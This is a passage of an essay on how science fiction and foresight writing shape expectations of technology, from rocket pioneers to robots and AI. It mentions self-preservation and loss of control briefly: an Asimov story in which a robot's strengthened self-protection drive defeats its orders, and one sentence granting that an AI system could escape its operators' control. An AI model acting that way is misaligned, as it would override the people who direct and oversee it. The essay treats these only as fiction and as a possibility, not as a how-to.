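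The team then invited specialists in technology, security and foresight to a workshop, where they paid special attention to combinations of technologies. In one of the smaller groups, a participant remarked that people might sell the new self-repairing products on the black market. The remark drew little attention at the time, but when the team reviewed the results later, it changed the black market to a flea market where people could trade old things from before the new technology that still worked.

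The change of setting shows what a story can add to a list of ratings. The experts could score the severity of the threat without asking who still owns an old-fashioned chair or what it would now be worth. To write the scene, the author also had to decide how the characters earn their living, if they do, and what they want and fear. Hauptman and Steinmüller consider this pressure to be realistic about small things one of the main advantages of the fictional style. They are describing their own experience as writers, which doesn't establish whether the story helps its readers as much.

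Hauptman and Steinmüller also describe the method's risks. A writer can add so much colour that readers lose sight of the subject, or imply a judgement through an adjective. Steinmüller's story had to avoid disparaging the new products, since it was about one way of abusing them and not about whether people should have them. The team rejected the title "To Dust and Ashes" as too melodramatic. Hauptman and Steinmüller recommend that a small group of editors or experts from the project review such a story, but they warn against too much feedback, because contradictory comments can lead to endless revisions or leave the story incoherent.

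## How do fictional robots and thinking machines shape what people expect of AI?

A foresight team's short story may reach a few hundred readers, while a film about robots can reach millions of people who weren't looking for a picture of the future. In the 1995 report, Steinmüller hypothesized that people therefore think about the future mostly in terms and images that they borrow from science fiction or that recur in it. Engineers and investors think in these images too, so fiction affects what gets built.

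The words "or recur in it" make the hypothesis easier to defend but harder to test. Suppose most people picture AI as an artificial servant that may turn on its master. They could have got this picture from a film, or they and the screenwriter could both have got it from much older stories. Seeßlen (2026), in *Angstlust, Euphorie und Dystopia*, favours the second explanation and treats AI as a secular successor to gods, demons and androids. A survey that only asked people what they imagine would not show which explanation is right.

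The claim that fictional images influence which machines get built needs separate evidence, because engineers might have built the same machines without any fiction. Steinmüller's main evidence comes from the early history of rocketry.

### Guiding images and warning images

Steinmüller's 2010 essay on this subject, in the collection by Hauss and colleagues, takes the concept of the guiding image from a 1992 study by Meinolf Dierkes and others. A guiding image is a shared picture of a desirable technology. As a guide, it combines what people know and feel about what is feasible and desirable into one goal, so that specialists with different training can work towards it together. As an image, it helps them think and makes them want to take part. The "paperless office" did both, and a programmer, a manager and a scanner manufacturer could each tell from the phrase roughly what to do next.

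A warning image is a shared picture of something people want to prevent. It often appears alongside its positive counterpart. In the same collection, Thomas Macho argues that technical utopias produce their own nightmares almost automatically. Computer-guided surgery, for example, promises to relieve the fear of illness and scalpels, but it also brings to mind a machine that suddenly pursues its own interests. Macho adds that researchers have a financial reason to stress the benefits, since anyone who admitted to having no idea whether a fusion reactor or a quantum computer would ever work would lose the chance of a grant.

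Warning images don't necessarily hold a technology back. Kehl and Coenen (2016), in *Technologien und Visionen der Mensch-Maschine-Entgrenzung*, a report for the German parliament, observe that celebrities who warn against a self-aware AI also popularise it and draw attention to a technology that does not yet exist. Readers who are warned that such a machine might take over the world also learn that prominent people think somebody can build it.

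### How the rocket replaced the cannon

Until the early 1920s, authors sent their characters into space by any means that sounded scientific. Verne used a cannon, Kurd Laßwitz (1897) and Wells (1901) used forms of antigravity, and others used airships. Then nearly all authors suddenly switched to rockets. By then, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had published the theory of rocket flight in 1903, and Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth, a Romanian-German pioneer, had followed. So the novelists took the guiding image of space travel by rocket from the engineers and spread it.

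Early rocket engineers often came to rocketry through fiction, and several wrote it themselves. Verne's novels inspired Oberth, who later put part of a novella about a flight round the Moon into his main scientific work. Tsiolkovsky published a story set on the Moon ten years before his theory, and he believed that fantasy had to come first, then calculation and finally construction. Laurence Manning, a co-founder of the American Interplanetary Society, included Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation in a short story.

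That equation also shows why the pioneers needed the public. It gives the speed a rocket gains as Δv = vₑ · ln(m₀/m₁), where vₑ is the exhaust speed, m₀ the rocket's mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. To gain 9 kilometres per second, roughly what it takes to reach orbit, a rocket with an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres per second must weigh e³, or about 20, times as much at the start as at the end. Nobody could build such a rocket as a hobby, and governments were not yet funding the work in the 1920s.

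The film industry funded rocket development for a while. For *Frau im Mond* ("Woman in the Moon", 1929), the director Fritz Lang brought Oberth to Berlin to design a convincing spaceship and build a real rocket, which the studio wanted to launch at the premiere as an advertisement. Oberth received 10,000 marks. He had taken on too much and the rocket never flew, but Steinmüller thinks the attempt still advanced German rocketry considerably.

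The pioneers cared enough about the image to object when a famous author ignored it. In *Things to Come* (1936), a film that H. G. Wells helped to write, an electric gun launches travellers into space in 2036. The British Interplanetary Society printed a furious review in its journal. The reviewer was right about the physics. To reach about 11 kilometres per second in the roughly 270-metre barrel of Verne's gun, a capsule would have to accelerate at v²/2L, more than 20,000 times the acceleration of gravity. But the society worried mainly that the public might conclude from an impossible gun that space travel itself was a fantasy.

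Generalising from this case, Steinmüller proposes that a popular guiding image helps an emerging field of technology recruit young people, win over the public and raise money, and also supplies some of the field's basic concepts. The hypothesis applies only to this early phase. Once spaceflight became routine, its experts no longer needed novelists, who in turn lost interest in rocket engines.

Steinmüller's evidence is strongest for the claim that science fiction drew people into rocketry. Tsiolkovsky, Goddard, Oberth and many younger engineers all said that stories about space had drawn them to the field. Like Szilard's debt to Wells, this rests on people's own recollections, which leave out the many readers of Verne who went into other work. In 1953 Clarke had little doubt that a survey of leading rocket engineers would confirm the influence, but he was guessing at the result. It is also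 often impossible to establish whether an engineer or an author had an idea first. Tsiolkovsky and Laßwitz, for example, both described crewed space stations shortly before 1900.

Robot stories contained no usable account of how a machine could think, unlike the rocket stories of the 1920s, which contained the principle that later worked. Asimov gave his robots "positronic brains", but that is only a name. Fiction could therefore give AI researchers a goal but hardly any help in reaching it.

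### A machine that stands for a person

A fictional robot is both a technical idea and a metaphor, Steinmüller wrote in 1995, whereas a fictional rocket is usually just a rocket. The robot can stand for another human being, a stranger whose inner life we have to guess at, or for the fear of becoming an appendage of machines.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, forced labour. In the play, a company sells robots made of artificial flesh as cheap workers, until the robots rise up and kill almost everyone. Three years after the Russian Revolution, it was easy to understand this as a story about employers who see only labour power in the people who work for them. Someone who read the play only as a technical forecast would miss that meaning and learn nothing about how to make a robot.

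Asimov needed his Three Laws of Robotics to fail in interesting ways, but they look like a specification, so readers are even more tempted to take them literally. A robot may not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert (2026), in *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*, count the laws among the inspirations for AI ethics. In "Runaround" (1942), a robot on Mercury receives a casually worded order to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. Its makers have strengthened its drive to protect itself because it was expensive, so it circles the pool at the distance where the second and third laws balance, while the men who sent it run out of time.

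The metaphor also affects what people fear. *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024* (Wylutzki and Kettlitz, 2024), a yearbook with AI as its main theme, includes an essay by the science fiction writers Judith and Christian Vogt, who find a good deal of guilt in stories of robot rebellion. The Vogts argue that people know they exploit one another and damage the planet, so they imagine a rational machine that would condemn them for it. The Vogts also see the servant's role in real products. Companies gave assistants such as Siri and Alexa female voices, repeating the old stereotype of the helpful, subordinate woman.

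Human workers rebel because they are tired, underpaid or humiliated. If fictional robots rebel because they represent such workers, their rebellion is not evidence that software will do the same. But an AI system could still escape its operators' control for reasons unrelated to resentment, and dismissing that danger because it resembles a film also means judging AI by fiction.

### The maid in the tin skirt

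Steinmüller noticed in 1995 that the household robot, a stock figure of science fiction, had reappeared in experts' forecasts for 2025. He took this as a sign that experts, too, draw on the same images as everyone else. A simpler explanation is that few people enjoy housework, so experts and novelists could have arrived at the same wish independently.

In 2010 Steinmüller listed the household robot, the flying car, teleportation and the warp drive as fixed images that can mislead people. He wrote that such images survive because they fulfil wishes, even when the technology would cost too much for the benefit it brings or conflict with the laws of physics. He objected to the household robot, the "maid in a tin skirt", more because she was a cliché than for technical or economic reasons.

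Calling the humanlike robot servant a cliché is a weak argument against its feasibility, since engineers can build a cliché. It works better as advice to forecasters. People want clean dishes, and a dishwasher provides them without arms or a face. By 2025 many households owned a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, while humanlike servants were still very rare. But builders design stairs, door handles and kitchen cupboards for human bodies, so engineers have good reason to give a humanlike shape to a machine that must use all of them. Steinmüller advised caution here, because nobody has a theory that separates the possible from the impossible.

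Steinmüller was harsher about Hans Moravec, an American roboticist whose visions he called science fiction with the fiction removed. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, and described a robot surgeon that transfers a patient's mind to a computer by scanning the brain layer by layer. Novelists had used such ideas for decades, but Moravec presented them in a non-fiction book, without characters or plot.

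Much of science fiction's value for foresight lies in its plots. Steinmüller recalls in 2010 that Lem repeatedly worked out what would happen if people could copy a person, whether by teleportation or by recording the contents of a brain. If two versions of the same man existed, for example, a court might have to decide which one owned his house. A forecaster can leave such questions aside and concentrate on computing power. Readers also know that a novel is fiction, but they have less reason to doubt the same idea when it comes from a robotics laboratory.

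### The computer that authors missed

According to the 1995 report, science fiction authors anticipated the humanlike robot but did not foresee how computers would develop and imagined them growing ever larger. In Asimov's "Franchise" (1955), the computer Multivac is half a mile long and three storeys high.

Asimov's picture was a reasonable extrapolation, because the computers of his day filled rooms and more computing power meant more vacuum tubes. He didn't foresee that engineers would shrink the components until a computer fitted into a pocket. Murray Leinster anticipated some of the consequences in "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), in which families have a machine at home that is connected to a network and answers any question, including how to commit a murder. The story refutes the claim that no author foresaw this, but a single story can't show that science fiction writers in general did.

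The humanlike robot may have led people to overlook the computer. People who imagine a thinking machine as a metal person look for progress in walking, grasping and facial expression. The Vogts point out that almost all fictional AIs have bodies, one of the clearest differences between them and the programs that now write texts and draw pictures. Asimov's Multivac, however, has aged better than its reputation suggests. People talk to a chatbot on a small device, but the model runs in a data centre that can be as large as anything Asimov described.

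### Old visions and current machines

Steinmüller has continued to write about AI. He lists "Künstliche Intelligenz – Verheissungen und Mythen" ("Artificial Intelligence: Promises and Myths", 2018) and "Kann Künstliche Intelligenz Zukunftsforschung?" ("Can Artificial Intelligence Do Futures Research?", 2022) among his articles. The yearbook by Wylutzki and Kettlitz contains his "Meine Erfahrungen mit künstlicher Intelligenz" ("My Experiences with Artificial Intelligence").

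Kehl and Coenen examined for the German parliament how closely the AI debate follows earlier speculation. They found that far-reaching visions strongly influence public discussion of AI and robots, and that a fairly small circle of scientists, authors and industrialists produces most of them. The visions were mostly old. The debate about superintelligence, for instance, revived ideas of the 1960s, above all the mathematician Irving John Good's argument that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. The new development in 2016 was that leading figures of the computer industry joined the discussion and paid for research on it.

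Good's career also shows that ideas travelled both ways between science and fiction. Good, a mathematician, advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), much as Oberth had advised Lang. In the film, the computer HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew, so viewers who learned from it to fear thinking machines were partly influenced by Good.

An old vision can still come true. Lucian wrote about a voyage to the Moon in the second century, long before anyone made one. In 2016 Kehl and Coenen reported that scientists had lost much of their interest in reproducing general human intelligence and preferred to solve specific problems. In 2024 the Vogts still considered general AI the kind furthest from realisation. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, hold long conversations and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Kehl and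 Coenen described the research of their time accurately, but the scepticism they reported was a poor guide to the next ten years.

### From the cinema to the product launch

Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert distinguish three stages in how elements of fiction enter corporate and political talk. The first is science fiction, as commentary on technology from outside. The second is the "fictional technofuture", in which companies, ministries or researchers borrow images from science fiction to explain or promote a project. The third is the "sociotechnical fiction", a statement within science and technology that is not yet true but that people treat as fact when they plan research or invest money. The gesture-controlled screen in the film *Minority Report* (2002) can pass through all three, first as a prop, then as an engineer's reference in a presentation, and finally as a goal in a research plan.

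Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert take their examples of borrowing from well-known entrepreneurs. Jeff Bezos introduced Amazon's delivery drones in 2013 by saying they looked like science fiction but weren't. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that AI was the technology people had always wanted and that it had been discussed in science fiction for a very long time. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert object that Altman treats the stories as predictions and ignores that authors often used AI as a metaphor for social questions.

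Developers of AI assistants have likewise referred to *Her* (2013), a film in which a lonely man falls in love with an operating system that has a warm female voice. It leaves him after he discovers that it is in love with hundreds of other users. A company that invokes the film to advertise a voice assistant uses the voice while ignoring the plot. Steinmüller had accused Moravec of the same kind of selective borrowing.

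This account fits the rocketry case well. Familiar images help developers talk to funders and customers who don't understand the technology, just as the rocket pioneers used films to win support. But the examples show only that executives refer to science fiction, and Bezos might have sold drones just as well without it. To demonstrate influence, a historian would need to find a decision that a story changed, such as engineers adding a feature no customer had requested after they saw it in a film.

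The category of sociotechnical fictions is also broad. Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert include artificial general intelligence because they see no consensus or empirical evidence that it is viable. That position is hard to maintain given what general-purpose models can now do, although a godlike machine billions of times more powerful than all human minds remains speculative. They also include nuclear fusion, which physicists have produced in laboratories for decades, though not yet in a commercial power station. Because the category covers both speculation and reactions already achieved in the laboratory, it doesn't help an investor decide which promises to believe.

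### Measuring the effect on attitudes

Experiments can show whether a story changes how people feel about a machine. The psychologists Martina Mara and Markus Appel published a field experiment in 2015 in which 75 people met Telenoid, a remote-controlled robot with a humanlike face that many find unsettling. Beforehand, some read a science fiction story about the robot, some read a factual leaflet, and some read nothing. Those who read the story found the robot less eerie than the other two groups did. The leaflet did not have this effect, so information alone can't explain the difference.

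A survey by Shyam Sundar, Franklin Waddell and Eun Hwa Jung (2016) is consistent with this. They asked 379 older adults in the United States about robots they remembered from films and other media. The more robots participants could recall, the less anxious they were about real ones. The causation may be reversed here, since people who like robots presumably watch more films about them.

Both results contradict the common assumption that science fiction mainly makes people afraid of machines. They provide less evidence about Steinmüller's hypothesis, which concerns what people think is possible as well as how they feel. Mara and Appel measured reactions shortly after a single story, whereas the hypothesis is about images that people absorb over decades. Both studies also predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which gave a large public its first long conversations with a machine. Since then,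 researchers measuring the influence of fictional robots have had to separate it from what people have learned by using AI themselves.
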